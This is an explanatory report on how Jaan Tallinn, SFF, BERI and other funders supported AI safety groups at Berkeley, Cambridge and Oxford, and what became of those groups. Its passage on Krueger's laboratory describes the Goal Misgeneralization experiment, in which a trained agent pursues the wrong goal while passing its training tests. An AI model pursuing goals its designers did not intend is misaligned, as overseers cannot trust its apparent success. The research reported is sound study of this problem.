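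Researchers use the library to check whether a new method is better than the old ones. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) point out in *imitation* that small programming details can change results a great deal, so a badly written version of an old method can make a new one look better than it is. They compared their programs with earlier results and wrote automated tests that cover 98% of the code. The developers of Stable Baselines3, a popular library for reinforcement learning, dropped their own imitation algorithms in favour of the library's.

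This is almost exactly the work BERI described for an engineer in 2017. Steven Wang was the main developer of the original version, and Russell calls Wang a research engineer at CHAI in a 2022 report. Open Philanthropy gave BERI money in 2019 to hire such engineers, so BERI may well have employed Wang. But Russell does not name an employer, and Gleave and colleagues list Wang under ETH Zurich, where Wang went to take a master's degree. They thank nine outside contributors by name and do not mention BERI.

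Even if BERI did employ Wang, it could take credit for only part of the library. Wang wrote the first version in TensorFlow, a programming framework. Scott Emmons, then at Berkeley, led the move to a newer framework, with help from Sam Toyer. Staff at FAR AI, which Adam Gleave founded, did much of the later testing and documentation. SFF recommended $524,000 of Tallinn's money for FAR AI in the second round of 2022, the year of the paper, so Tallinn may have helped pay for the library without BERI's involvement.

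The same problem arises with Cody Wild, another CHAI research engineer. Wild worked with Gleave and others on *Adversarial Policies*, which showed that an opponent can defeat a trained AI system by behaving in a seemingly random way. Wild also worked with Wang and ten others on *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether a machine copies demonstrations better if it also learns to pick out the useful information in images. The team tried five ways of doing this on ten tasks, with at least five runs of each combination, so one set of results took at least 250 training runs. The methods helped on average, but so did simply training the machine on altered copies of its images, which was much easier.

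A study like this needs a lot of engineering, and the team released its code so that others could build on it. Open Philanthropy's money was meant to make this kind of project possible. But Chen and colleagues list both Wild and Wang under UC Berkeley, which shows where they worked and not necessarily who paid them. An engineer who works with students every day on their projects is doing what BERI intended, but a reader of the resulting paper may never learn that BERI was involved.

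*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, thanks BERI for research support. This confirms that BERI's help reached published work outside CHAI.

The interns' papers are no easier to credit to a funder. CHAI had eight interns in the summer of 2020, according to its *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020). They included Cynthia Chen, who was first author on the comparison of training methods, and Eric Michaud, Stephen Casper and Charlotte Roman, who each wrote a paper with their mentors and others at CHAI. The internships were productive, but they took place before Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $500,000 for stipends, so that grant cannot have paid for them.

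BERI can therefore take firm credit for the workshop coordinator and the web developer, and probably for some of the engineering. CHAI's researchers published 54 papers between the middle of 2020 and the end of 2021, but it is impossible to tell from the papers how many BERI made possible or only helped to finish sooner. In 2022, users across all of BERI's collaborations told it that about a third of the projects it had helped would not otherwise have happened. The requests and working hours that BERI planned to record would be better evidence, but it intended to show these only to funders.

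### SFF's awards by route

SFF recommended $2,974,000 for CHAI between 2020 and 2023, almost the same amount as Open Philanthropy gave BERI for its work with the centre. All but $250,000 came from Tallinn. SFF lists the following awards, all for general support.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Source | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of 2020 | CHAI | $779,000 | Tallinn | UC Berkeley Foundation |
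| First round of 2021 | Andrew Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | Tallinn | UC Berkeley Foundation |
| Second round of 2021 | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $248,000 and $250,000 | Tallinn and McCaleb | BERI |
| Second round of 2022 | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $168,000 | Tallinn | BERI |
| First round of 2023 | BERI-CHAI collaboration | $631,000 | Tallinn | BERI |

Of the total, $1,677,000 went directly to Berkeley and $1,297,000 went through BERI. The $779,000 for CHAI was Tallinn's largest award in its round. Tallinn still sent a large gift directly to Berkeley after BERI had worked with CHAI for three years.

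The next award funded the work of Critch, who had become CHAI's first research scientist in 2018 and had also co-founded BERI and SFF. The sum is more than one scientist would normally earn in a year, so it probably covered several years or other costs as well. Critch had a university post, and paying the university was the simplest way to support it.

After that, all of SFF's awards for CHAI went to BERI. SFF has not explained the change. It may reflect the same division of labour as Open Philanthropy's two grants of November 2019, which funded researchers through the university and practical help through BERI. But the $779,000 was for the centre as a whole, which could have spent it on either. BERI may also have received the later awards because it was the one that applied to SFF, for its work with CHAI. If so, the table is little evidence of whether Tallinn preferred one route to the other.

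Awards for the collaboration fell from $498,000 in 2021 to $168,000 in 2022, then rose to $631,000 in 2023. BERI had told Open Philanthropy in 2017 that it needed at least a year's funding in hand before it could make promises to contractors. Awards that varied this much would have made such promises risky without other donors or reserves.

### CHAI's funding since 2023

SFF has not listed an award to CHAI by name, or to BERI's collaboration with it, since the first round of 2023, and it gives no reason. Its table includes only successful applicants, so CHAI and BERI may have stopped applying or may have applied and failed to persuade the recommenders.

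Changes in who does the research may partly explain why Tallinn's money moved elsewhere, but nobody involved has confirmed this. Critch now works at CHAI only part-time and spends most of his time running a company, Encultured AI, according to CHAI's *Our People*. Gleave left to run FAR AI, for which SFF recommended $3.09 million in the first round of 2023, nearly five times its award for BERI's work with CHAI in the same round. The Future of Life Institute describes FAR AI as a home for projects too large for academics to lead. A donor who wants to pay for a lot of engineering can now support such an organisation and has less need to add engineers to a university group.

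Some of the money still goes to professors connected with CHAI. In 2024 SFF recommended $365,000 for Emma Pierson, a CHAI professor who uses machine learning to study inequality and healthcare. The 2026 award of $297,000 was for healthcare AI at Berkeley, but SFF does not name the professor. It may also be for Pierson's work, or for that of Serina Chang, another CHAI professor, who studies public health. Both awards went by the direct route, and CHAI may not have received any of the money.

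CHAI has continued to depend on gifts. Russell (2023) wrote in *Progress Report* that independent donors supported the centre. He also reported its first government-funded workshop, in October 2022, where 51 people met in Berkeley to plan research on AI systems that their designers can prove to be safe. The US National Science Foundation paid for it. Funding for one workshop is not regular income, so gifts probably remain CHAI's main support. Tallinn may still be a donor, since he also gives money outside SFF's rounds.

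BERI also still employs J.P. Gonzales, Russell's executive assistant, who works for CHAI from San Diego and arranges travel, events and publicity. BERI gave similar help with the first workshop in 2017, but this job is ongoing. SFF's general support for BERI may cover part of the cost, in which case Tallinn is still helping to pay for CHAI's work indirectly.

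## Cambridge: the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and David Krueger's laboratory

Tallinn and two professors founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In 2021, SFF recommended $1 million of Tallinn's money for David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was starting a laboratory at the university. BERI worked with both CSER and Krueger's laboratory but handled little of the money. SFF has recommended about $1.57 million for Cambridge groups since 2019, all but $57,000 of it to the university or its American fundraising charity.

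### The founding of CSER

Tallinn founded the centre with Huw Price, Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, and Martin Rees, the cosmologist and Astronomer Royal. They announced it in 2012, soon after the university's 800th anniversary. Their aim, according to the University of Cambridge, was to reduce the risk that "we might not be around to celebrate its millennium".

A donation from Tallinn got the centre started. The University of Cambridge, in *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, describes it as generous but gives no sum. The founders wanted to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources and scientific reputation to the dangers of new technology. Tallinn could have paid researchers to work on this anywhere, but his own institute would not have had Cambridge's name or two well-known professors to vouch for a fairly new subject.

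CSER's first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, and the full-time team later grew to fourteen. The team studies biological and environmental risks as well as AI, so a gift to the centre as a whole supports much more than AI safety. CSER also helped establish the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to *Support us*, and the two centres now belong to the same institute.

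Other donors have since paid for some of the centre's most important needs. The largest gift with a published figure is $1 million from the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded. It allowed CSER to offer its next director a five-year post, and Matthew Connelly started in July 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023) states that the centre could not have recruited a director without this support. The claim comes from the funder itself but is plausible, because few good candidates would leave a secure job for one funded for only a year.

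The centre that Connelly took over had produced 24 publications in 2022, including papers on catastrophic climate change and on preparing for huge volcanic eruptions. It had also held a conference on catastrophic risk and advised the British government, the European Union and the World Health Organization, among others.

Carl Feinberg, a private donor, came to CSER through his friendship with Rees. In the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Feinberg worries about a flood or solar flare that could cut off a region's electricity, and about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Because CSER had several founders and studied several subjects, it could appeal to donors who did not share Tallinn's priorities.

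### SFF's awards to Cambridge

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists seven awards for groups at the university, all for general support.

| Round | Group | Amount | Source | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2019 | CSER | $40,000 | SFF's donor-advised fund | University of Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | CSER | $50,000 | SFF's donor-advised fund | Cambridge in America |
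| First round of 2020 | BERI-CSER collaboration | $20,000 | Tallinn | BERI |
| First round of 2021 | CSER | $145,000 | Tallinn | Cambridge in America |
| First round of 2021 | BERI-CSER collaboration | $37,000 | Tallinn | BERI |
| First round of 2021 | Krueger's research group | $1,000,000 | Tallinn | Cambridge in America |
| 2024 | AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme | $280,000 | Tallinn | University of Cambridge |

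The money for the two 2019 awards probably came originally from Tallinn, since SFF's initial funding came from his donations to BERI, but the awards are not in his name.

CSER and its collaboration with BERI received $292,000, about four-fifths of it directly and the rest through BERI, whereas SFF recommended that more than two-fifths of its money for Berkeley's CHAI go to BERI. The largest CSER award, $145,000, came to only about $10,000 for each of the centre's fourteen team members. An award of that size could extend a contract or pay for a project, but the centre did not depend on it.

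### What BERI could add

CSER already had administrators and a university payroll, so BERI's help was useful mainly where these were slow or inflexible. SFF lists the $20,000 and the $37,000 only as support for the collaboration, so the best guide to how the money was meant to be spent is what BERI offered all the groups it worked with.

According to BERI's discussion post *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty*, BERI could hire a copy editor, pay contractors in other countries, keep up monthly software subscriptions and buy from suppliers that a university did not use. It could also hire a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. In its 2021 call for new partners, BERI also listed food, equipment and an Uber account for travel.

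Most of these things are cheap, but they are hard to get from a university because its purchasing and hiring rules are the same for small jobs as for large ones. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate in EvEx (Fixed Term)* (2026), which advertised a post at CSER, gave applicants 40 days to respond. That is sensible for a contract of about three years, but a month's work could need to be finished before applications closed.

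Such needs could be small. In 2021 another funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $6,917 for a research assistant to help Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin at CSER apply the lessons of COVID-19 to other global catastrophes. The fund made the grant outside its usual round and called it timely. The $57,000 that SFF recommended for BERI's work with CSER would have paid for eight such assistants at that price.

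BERI may have spent more than $57,000 on CSER, because it also had general funds. It had given university groups over $1 million worth of support by its May 2020 call, and over $2 million worth by its 2021 call. But these totals also cover Berkeley and Oxford, and BERI did not break them down by group in either call.

BERI's post also raises the possibility that existential risk researchers need this help more than others because they do stranger things, but its author thinks this unlikely. If that is right, a researcher on global poverty would have the same trouble buying software. CSER's advantage was having donors who would pay to avoid it.

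### From the centre to its AI programme

SFF has not listed an award to CSER by name since the first round of 2021. Its next award to Cambridge was $280,000 in 2024 for the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, which studies the long-term effects and governance of AI and draws on researchers from CSER and the Leverhulme Centre. The award was nearly as large as the total SFF had recommended for CSER and its BERI collaboration over the previous five years.

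The change fits Tallinn's priorities, since money for an AI programme does not pay for research on volcanoes. It may equally reflect who applied.

Also in 2024, SFF's Initiative Committee recommended $16,000 for Haydn Belfield, to supplement a scholarship for work on the international governance of dangerous technologies. The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists Belfield as an academic project manager at CSER. The recipient was Belfield personally, so neither the university nor BERI had to handle the money. Paying an individual directly works for one person's living costs but not for a team that needs contracts and equipment.

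SFF has listed no award to any group at the university in 2025 or 2026. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which appears in the 2026 list, is in Massachusetts. CSER has continued to operate without an award, and in April 2026 it advertised a research post that runs until 31 July 2029. It became part of the university's new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023, and its staff include an assistant professor who works on health security.

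UK Research and Innovation, the British government's main research funder, pays for that post through the Evidence Exchange, a large programme in which universities across the country will look for new ways for civil servants to use research. The programme is not closely related to human extinction, and a project grant gives the centre less freedom than general support from a donor. But the grant will pay for staff for three years, which no SFF award has promised CSER.

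### What Cambridge in America does

Three of the seven awards, including Krueger's, named as the receiving charity Cambridge in America, a US charity that raises money for the University of Cambridge. Many universities outside the US have one because American taxpayers can usually deduct gifts to American charities but not to foreign ones.

A donor who wants to support a laboratory in Cambridge gives money to Cambridge in America and names the laboratory as the intended recipient. The charity's board has to keep the final say over the money, because otherwise the donor would in effect be deducting a foreign gift. The charity then makes a grant to the university for the laboratory, and the university credits the laboratory. After that, the money follows the direct route. Unlike BERI, Cambridge in America does no hiring or buying for the laboratory.

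The arrangement also saves American foundations and donor-advised funds some work. Before paying a foreign organisation directly, they generally have to establish that it is equivalent to a US public charity or supervise how it spends the grant. SFF's table has an example of the first method from 2023, where the entry for Holtman Systems Research, a small research group, includes "Equivalency Determination" next to the receiving charity's name.

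Tallinn is Estonian and may not need an American tax deduction for every gift. SFF also named the university itself as the receiving charity in 2019 and 2024, so using the American charity was evidently convenient but not required. The choice of charity made little difference to the researchers, who dealt with the same university offices either way.

### Starting Krueger's laboratory

Krueger came to Cambridge in 2021 as an assistant professor in the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, a machine learning group in the engineering department. He wanted to study how AI systems learn, how they come to pursue the wrong goals, and how this could lead to human extinction. His earlier work on AI safety included *ARCHES*, a research agenda he wrote with Critch, who co-founded BERI and SFF.

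Krueger received his job offer after many deadlines for student funding had passed, so most of the people who wanted to do a doctorate with him could not apply for the usual scholarships that year. International students had few other funding options in Britain. He also needed computers. The lab he was joining had about two graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) per student, spread across many small machines, and none were of the latest kind, according to ARM Fund's *David Krueger*.

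The Long-Term Future Fund, the pool of donations that had helped to start BERI in 2017, awarded Krueger $200,000 in February 2021. Adam Gleave, who later founded FAR AI, explained the grant in the fund's *May 2021* report. He thought that CHAI was the only university laboratory with enough people working on technical AI safety, and that students who cared about the subject often ended up in laboratories that worked on something else. He estimated that graduates of a specialised laboratory would save six months to a year of catching up on the literature.

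Gleave thought the largest benefit might be indirect, though it was among the least certain. Many people in AI safety had come to it through effective altruism. A professor at a leading university could recruit able students who had never heard of effective altruism, and might change the minds of senior colleagues. This argument depends heavily on where the laboratory is. Gleave would not have funded a laboratory at just any university, because he believed about twenty of them produced most of the best academic work in AI. He considered Cambridge a good place but would have been even more enthusiastic about Stanford or MIT.

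Gleave also worried that, because the fund did not restrict how Krueger could use the money, it might support a student whom the fund would have turned down. He accepted this risk because Krueger had to make offers quickly, before other universities' deadlines, and had every reason to choose well. Gleave's more basic worry was that senior researchers might soon be plentiful, which would make one more supervisor less important. He judged that the grant was barely worth making on its short-term benefits alone.

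### The $120,000 that was to come back

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) expected SFF to want to support Krueger too, and the two agreed to share the cost. The first $120,000 of any SFF grant to him would go to LTFF instead. LTFF's grant also let Krueger make offers to students before SFF decided.

| SFF decides to give | Returned to the Long-Term Future Fund | Krueger's total from both |
|---|---|---|
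| Nothing | Nothing | $200,000 |
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| $120,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $120,000 | $1,080,000 |

Krueger would receive at least $200,000 whatever SFF decided, and more only if SFF granted over $120,000. The fund would end up paying between $80,000 and $200,000. SFF's speculation grants work in a similar way.

SFF then recommended $1 million, its fourth-largest award from Tallinn in that round. Krueger's laboratory gained $1.08 million from the two funders if the $1 million is the sum before the $120,000 repayment, or $1.2 million if SFF had already deducted it.

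The two funders were less independent than the agreement suggests. The Long-Term Future Fund had applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million, and in the same round SFF recommended that it receive $675,000 of Tallinn's money. Tallinn was therefore paying for most of Krueger's start at Cambridge and also supporting the fund that had advanced part of the money.

According to the same report, the fund gave Amon Elders, a student from abroad, $250,000 to do a doctorate in AI safety in Britain. At that price, the bridge grant would not have paid for one complete doctorate, and SFF's $1 million would have paid for four, with nothing left for computers. Some of Krueger's students could presumably find scholarships in later years, so the money may have gone further.

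Open Philanthropy recommended another $250,000 over four years, also through Cambridge in America. In April 2022 it also awarded BERI $40,000 for a collaboration with Krueger, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration*, and by August 2023 it had raised the sum to $140,050. That is well over twice what SFF recommended for BERI's work with CSER. A new professor has no administrators of his own, so he has more use for someone who can hire and buy on his behalf. BERI's share was still only about a tenth of the roughly $1.5 million that all these funders committed to the laboratory.

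### What the laboratory produced

The work most often associated with the group is *Goal Misgeneralization*, which Krueger wrote with several younger researchers. They looked for a failure that AI safety researchers had mostly discussed in theory, in which a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

*What is David Krueger working on?* describes one of their experiments, in which the researchers trained an AI agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still found its way through the maze, but it went to the top right-hand corner instead. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had led to the same behaviour during training, so the researchers could not tell from the agent's success that it had learned the wrong goal.

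The experiment is small and the agent's failure is harmless, but the result matters because it shows that a system can pass every test in training and still have a goal that its designers did not intend. The group also studied why neural networks perform well on some unfamiliar data and badly on other data. As with CHAI's software, it is hard to match a particular paper to a particular grant.

Krueger's influence outside the laboratory was easier to see. In 2023 he initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which many senior researchers signed, and he joined the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute as a research director. He was also a research affiliate of CSER, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023). Gleave had hoped that Krueger, as a new professor, would change the minds of senior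 people in the field, and the statement is the best evidence that he did. But he did not need a laboratory to write it, and his government work took time away from his students.

### When the professor moved

Krueger left for the University of Montreal in 2024, about three years after starting at Cambridge. He is a core academic member of Mila, a large AI institute in Quebec. Mila's page *David Scott Krueger* lists continuing ties to CHAI and CSER. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a non-profit that informs and organises the public about the risks of AI.

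Some people around the laboratory have stayed in the field. The ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* lists Fazl Barez as affiliated with both CSER and Krueger's laboratory. He is now one of two principal investigators at the TSG Lab in Oxford, which works on technical safety and governance. The funders hoped to encourage careers like this, but Krueger's group can take only part of the credit, because Barez already had a research post at Oxford while he was affiliated with it.

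SFF's list and Open Philanthropy's grant page do not show whether any of the money was left when Krueger moved. If Open Philanthropy's four-year grant began in 2021, as the laboratory did, it would have had about a year left. A gift to a university for one professor's group belongs to the university once received. When the professor leaves, the university can usually keep the balance for the remaining students, or agree with the donor to send it to the professor's new university or use it for something similar. Students enrolled at Cambridge may not want to move to Canada, and those who stay still need a supervisor.

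Money held by BERI is easier to move between universities. Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI was for a collaboration with Krueger and did not mention Cambridge, so BERI could in principle have kept hiring for him after he moved to Montreal. BERI's flexibility helped CSER find an assistant quickly, but it is more useful to a professor who may change universities.

Tallinn also funded Mila in 2024, when SFF's Initiative Committee recommended $4 million for the institute's work on safe AI. Nothing in SFF's list connects this grant to Krueger, who was one of many researchers there.

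### A top-up and a founding grant

SFF's awards to CSER were a small, low-risk addition to an established centre. CSER already had staff, other donors and a place in the university, so it could use the money soon after it arrived. For the same reason, it is difficult to say what difference the money made. Without it, CSER might have found $145,000 elsewhere or done slightly less, and the centre survived after the awards stopped.

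The $1 million for Krueger could change much more, because he had students to recruit and very little to offer them, and a large unrestricted gift let him plan several years ahead. But the whole investment depended on him staying at Cambridge. He left after three years, about as long as a British doctorate takes, so even a student who began in his first year might only just have finished.

The laboratory's closure does not make the grant a failure, because students keep their training and Krueger has continued to work on extinction risk from AI. But Tallinn's funding did not produce a lasting centre for technical AI safety at Cambridge, which was part of Gleave's case for funding the laboratory.

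CSER also began with a gift from Tallinn, but it lasted. It had three founders, two of them eminent Cambridge professors, and it created posts that others could fill, so it could recruit a new director when it needed one in 2023. Krueger's group was named after him, and nobody else at Cambridge could take his place.

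## Oxford and Stanford: groups that closed or left the university

Krueger's laboratory closed because its professor left. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford still had its founder, and at one time had more money than it could spend, but it closed after the university faculty it belonged to stopped it hiring. Tallinn supported FHI first through the university and then through BERI. Other groups he funded at Oxford and Stanford found legal hosts outside their universities, in some cases BERI.

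### An institute with money it could not spend

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that they took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI more capable than people, attracted much larger donors. In 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded FHI £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which FHI belonged. By the start of the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

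FHI never spent a large part of that grant because, according to Sandberg, the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it altogether. The Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's description of the grant, lists $12.25 million as committed and the rest as conditional on "successful hiring". FHI could therefore also lose the money for any appointment the faculty did not make.

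Small grants could also be delayed. In one case, the funder and the university had both approved the grant, but FHI's administrators still had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could use the money. At five minutes an email, this would take more than three working days. One of the administrators jokingly made it a unit of work called "the Oxford".

Bostrom still had some affection for the university. In a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints, he called it "the big creaky wheel" but thought its inefficiency left hiding places where odd research could develop. A respected university could also protect researchers from ridicule, which mattered to people who studied human extinction before many academics took the subject seriously.

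### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. FHI's closing statement gives the same dates as Sandberg and attributes the closure to "administrative headwinds" in the faculty.

Both accounts come from the institute, and neither gives the faculty's reasons. Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased and accepts part of the blame on FHI's behalf. He says FHI put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept its informal structure too long as it grew. The faculty may have had reasonable worries about an institute that wanted to appoint people faster than its administrators could cope with, often from disciplines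 other than philosophy.

FHI's employment policy made a hiring freeze more damaging. Because it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, the institute offered contracts of two or three years, which let it take chances on unusual candidates. Sandberg estimates that about 30% of people got an extension. If all 40 staff had contracts of two and a half years, 16 contracts would end each year, and FHI would have to replace the roughly 11 people who left to stay the same size. The true number was probably lower, since Bostrom and some others stayed much longer, but FHI still could not go long without hiring.

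Sandberg says the freeze led FHI to lose its lead researchers and especially a promising group of junior ones. By 2022, FHI could not even update its website.

### From the university to BERI

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported FHI in two consecutive rounds, the first of them in the year the freeze began.

| Round | Recipient | Amount | Source | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second round of 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $218,000 and $30,000 | "SAF" and Tallinn | University of Oxford |
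| First round of 2021 | BERI-FHI collaboration | $478,000 and $17,000 | Tallinn and McCaleb | BERI |
| First round of 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI, FHI | $253,000 and $17,000 | Tallinn and McCaleb | BERI |

FHI launched the Research Scholars Programme in 2018 because applicants for its ordinary jobs often seemed too attached to narrow topics. The programme gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. Tallinn's part of the 2020 award was small, and SFF identifies the larger source only by the initials "SAF". Open Philanthropy recommended far more, $3.12 million over two years, for FHI's programmes for early-career researchers. It also chose to pay the university, some time after May 2020. Because fundraising and hiring were frozen, it is unclear how much of either sum the programme could use.

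In the next round SFF sent its support for the institute to BERI and doubled the amount. It has not explained the change, but the freeze is an obvious reason. FHI already had money at the university that it could not spend, while BERI could use the new money to pay for help without the faculty's consent. The two organisations also knew each other, and BERI (2017) had named FHI in its first proposal to Open Philanthropy as a group it expected to support within a year.

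Other donors also funded FHI outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for FHI's administration and running costs and paid it through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that houses several effective altruism projects. In December 2022 it recommended another £1.5 million (about $1.8 million) for an office that FHI shared with several other organisations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. These grants and the $495,000 for BERI's collaboration came to about $2.7 million outside the university's accounts, of which BERI's share was less than a fifth.

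### Whether BERI helped

While the faculty refused to make appointments, BERI could still pay a contractor, buy software or organise a workshop for FHI, but it could not renew an Oxford contract or create a post there. It also could not have replaced the people FHI was losing, even if the faculty had welcomed replacements. The full $495,000 would have paid 11 people $45,000 each for one year.

Within these limits, BERI may well have made FHI's work easier. In January 2022 BERI surveyed people from all 14 of its university collaborations, which probably included FHI. The 28 who replied estimated that 54% of the projects BERI had helped would have gone ahead without it, but more slowly or with more effort on their part. Many of FHI's difficulties also involved delays or extra work. The survey was anonymous, so its results don't show whether anyone at FHI replied.

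Sandberg does not mention BERI in his account of FHI's history or in the lessons he draws from it. This omission is only weak evidence that BERI mattered little, because he also leaves out the grant that paid for the office.

BERI may only have delayed FHI's closure. FHI lasted about four years after the freeze began, but it would have survived for some of that time without outside help. It already had the money to pay for a three-year contract signed in early 2020, which ran until early 2023.

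BERI could also have worsened FHI's relations with the faculty. The faculty had stopped FHI from hiring, and may have resented an outside charity that hired people to work with the institute. Easy access to outside help may also have made FHI less careful about the relationships that Sandberg says it neglected. Sandberg does not suggest that either happened. SFF's award to BERI cannot have caused the hiring freeze, because it came afterward. Of the 23 people who answered the survey's question about harm, 22 said that BERI had not made any of their projects slower or more difficult. But BERI asked only about projects, so their answers do not rule out that the faculty became more hostile.

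No source establishes whether BERI eased FHI's problems, delayed their effect or added to them. Outside donors paid for offices, administration and BERI's services, but this support did not prevent FHI from closing when the faculty let its contracts run out. SFF has listed no award for FHI since the first round of 2021, three years before the closure.

Oxford as a whole was still willing to take Tallinn's money. In 2025 SFF recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and named the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund as the receiving charity. The initiative belongs to the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary part of the university that had provided FHI's first funding. A donor could therefore still give directly to Oxford a year after FHI closed, and the obstacle for FHI had been the faculty that employed its staff.

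### The Centre for the Governance of AI leaves Oxford

One of FHI's teams left the university before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements that might make AI development safe. The programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and grew into FHI's largest team. It left in 2021, according to Sandberg, to escape the Philosophy Faculty's bureaucratic restrictions.

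FHI liked to develop a neglected subject until others took it seriously, then move on to a new one. By that standard, GovAI's departure was a success, but it was also a heavy loss because GovAI was FHI's largest team and FHI could not hire another to replace it.

SFF has listed awards to GovAI in six rounds.

| Round | Amount | Source | Receiving charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of 2021 | $253,000 and $17,000 | Tallinn and McCaleb | BERI |
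| Second round of 2021 | $591,000 | Tallinn | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| First round of 2023 | $116,000 | Tallinn | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| Second round of 2023 | $5,000 | Tallinn | Effective Ventures Foundation |
| 2025 | $60,000 + $696,000‡ | Tallinn | Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. |
| 2026 | $552,000 + $274,000‡ | Tallinn | Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc. |

BERI was the receiving charity for GovAI only once, when SFF still listed GovAI as part of FHI. The award let donors support the team separately from the rest of the institute. It also kept the $270,000 out of Oxford's accounts shortly before the team left, so the team could in principle keep using it after the move. If Oxford had received the money, GovAI might have had to negotiate for whatever remained.

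SFF first named GovAI's own corporation as a recipient in 2025, four years after the team had left Oxford. A research group can announce its independence long before it has its own charity, payroll and board, and until then it needs another organization's. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement of that name, received GovAI's second award of 2021. The Centre's parent charity, later renamed Effective Ventures, received the two awards of 2023.

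BERI was probably not suited to filling that gap, because its main purpose was to help university groups. One person who answered BERI's survey complained of losing its support after leaving an organisation, and had to move the work's administration elsewhere. Another was not sure they could have set up their organisation without BERI. The published answers omit the organisations' names, so we can't tell whether either person had worked at GovAI.

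GovAI has done well outside Oxford. Tallinn's 2026 award to GovAI, including the matching pledge, was about three times what SFF had recommended through BERI. FHI's closure did not threaten GovAI's staff, who had stopped depending on the faculty three years earlier.

### The Oxford China Policy Lab stays with BERI

BERI has been a long-term home for the Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies dangers that could arise from competition between the United States and China, especially over AI. SFF has listed awards to the lab in five rounds since 2022, each time with BERI as the receiving charity.

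| Round | From Tallinn | From other donors |
|---|---|---|
| Second round of 2022 | $10,000 | None |
| Second round of 2023 | $1,000 | $252,000 from the Future of Life Institute |
| 2024 | $219,000 | None |
| 2025 | $480,000 + $239,000‡ | None |
| 2026 | $149,000 + $206,000‡ | $1,246,000 from Moskovitz |

The Oxford China Policy Lab is loosely connected with the university. The University of Oxford's profile *Scott Singer* describes the lab's co-founder and director as a doctoral student in international relations at Balliol College, and calls the lab "based at the University of Oxford". The Future of Life Institute's *Oxford China Policy Lab* (2023) uses almost the same words about the lab's researchers. In 2024 the lab held talks on relations between Britain and China and on China's nuclear strategy in seminar rooms at the Manor Road Building, according to OxTalks, the university's events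 listing. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative's *Scott Singer* lists him as a doctoral affiliate of the initiative, which is part of the university.

None of these descriptions places the Oxford China Policy Lab in a department or faculty. In its newsletter, the lab calls itself a hub for research "at Oxford", which could mean the university or the city. It draws on the university for people and meeting rooms, but SFF chose BERI to receive every award for the lab, which suggests that the lab is not legally part of the university.

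SFF's wording supports this reading. When BERI helped FHI, SFF listed the recipient as the "BERI-FHI Collaboration", and FHI remained part of Oxford. SFF's awards to the lab list the "Oxford China Policy Lab" itself and name BERI only as the receiving charity, which would fit BERI acting as the lab's fiscal sponsor. This is not conclusive, because SFF used similar wording in 2026 for a laboratory at the University of Chicago.

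If BERI is the lab's legal home, it can do much more for the lab than it could for FHI. It can sign contracts and employ staff without Oxford having to create a post. A faculty could refuse the lab a seminar room, but it could not freeze the lab's hiring or take control of its grants. The arrangement also suits a group run by a doctoral student, because universities usually want a member of staff to take responsibility for a research grant.

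This freedom leaves the lab less secure inside Oxford. The university has no obvious duty to keep it going, and students who help to run it will graduate. The lab also depends on BERI's administration and on a small number of donors. Moskovitz accounted for almost nine-tenths of its unconditional award in 2026. Tallinn's outright contribution fell by more than two-thirds from the year before, though Moskovitz's award may partly explain this.

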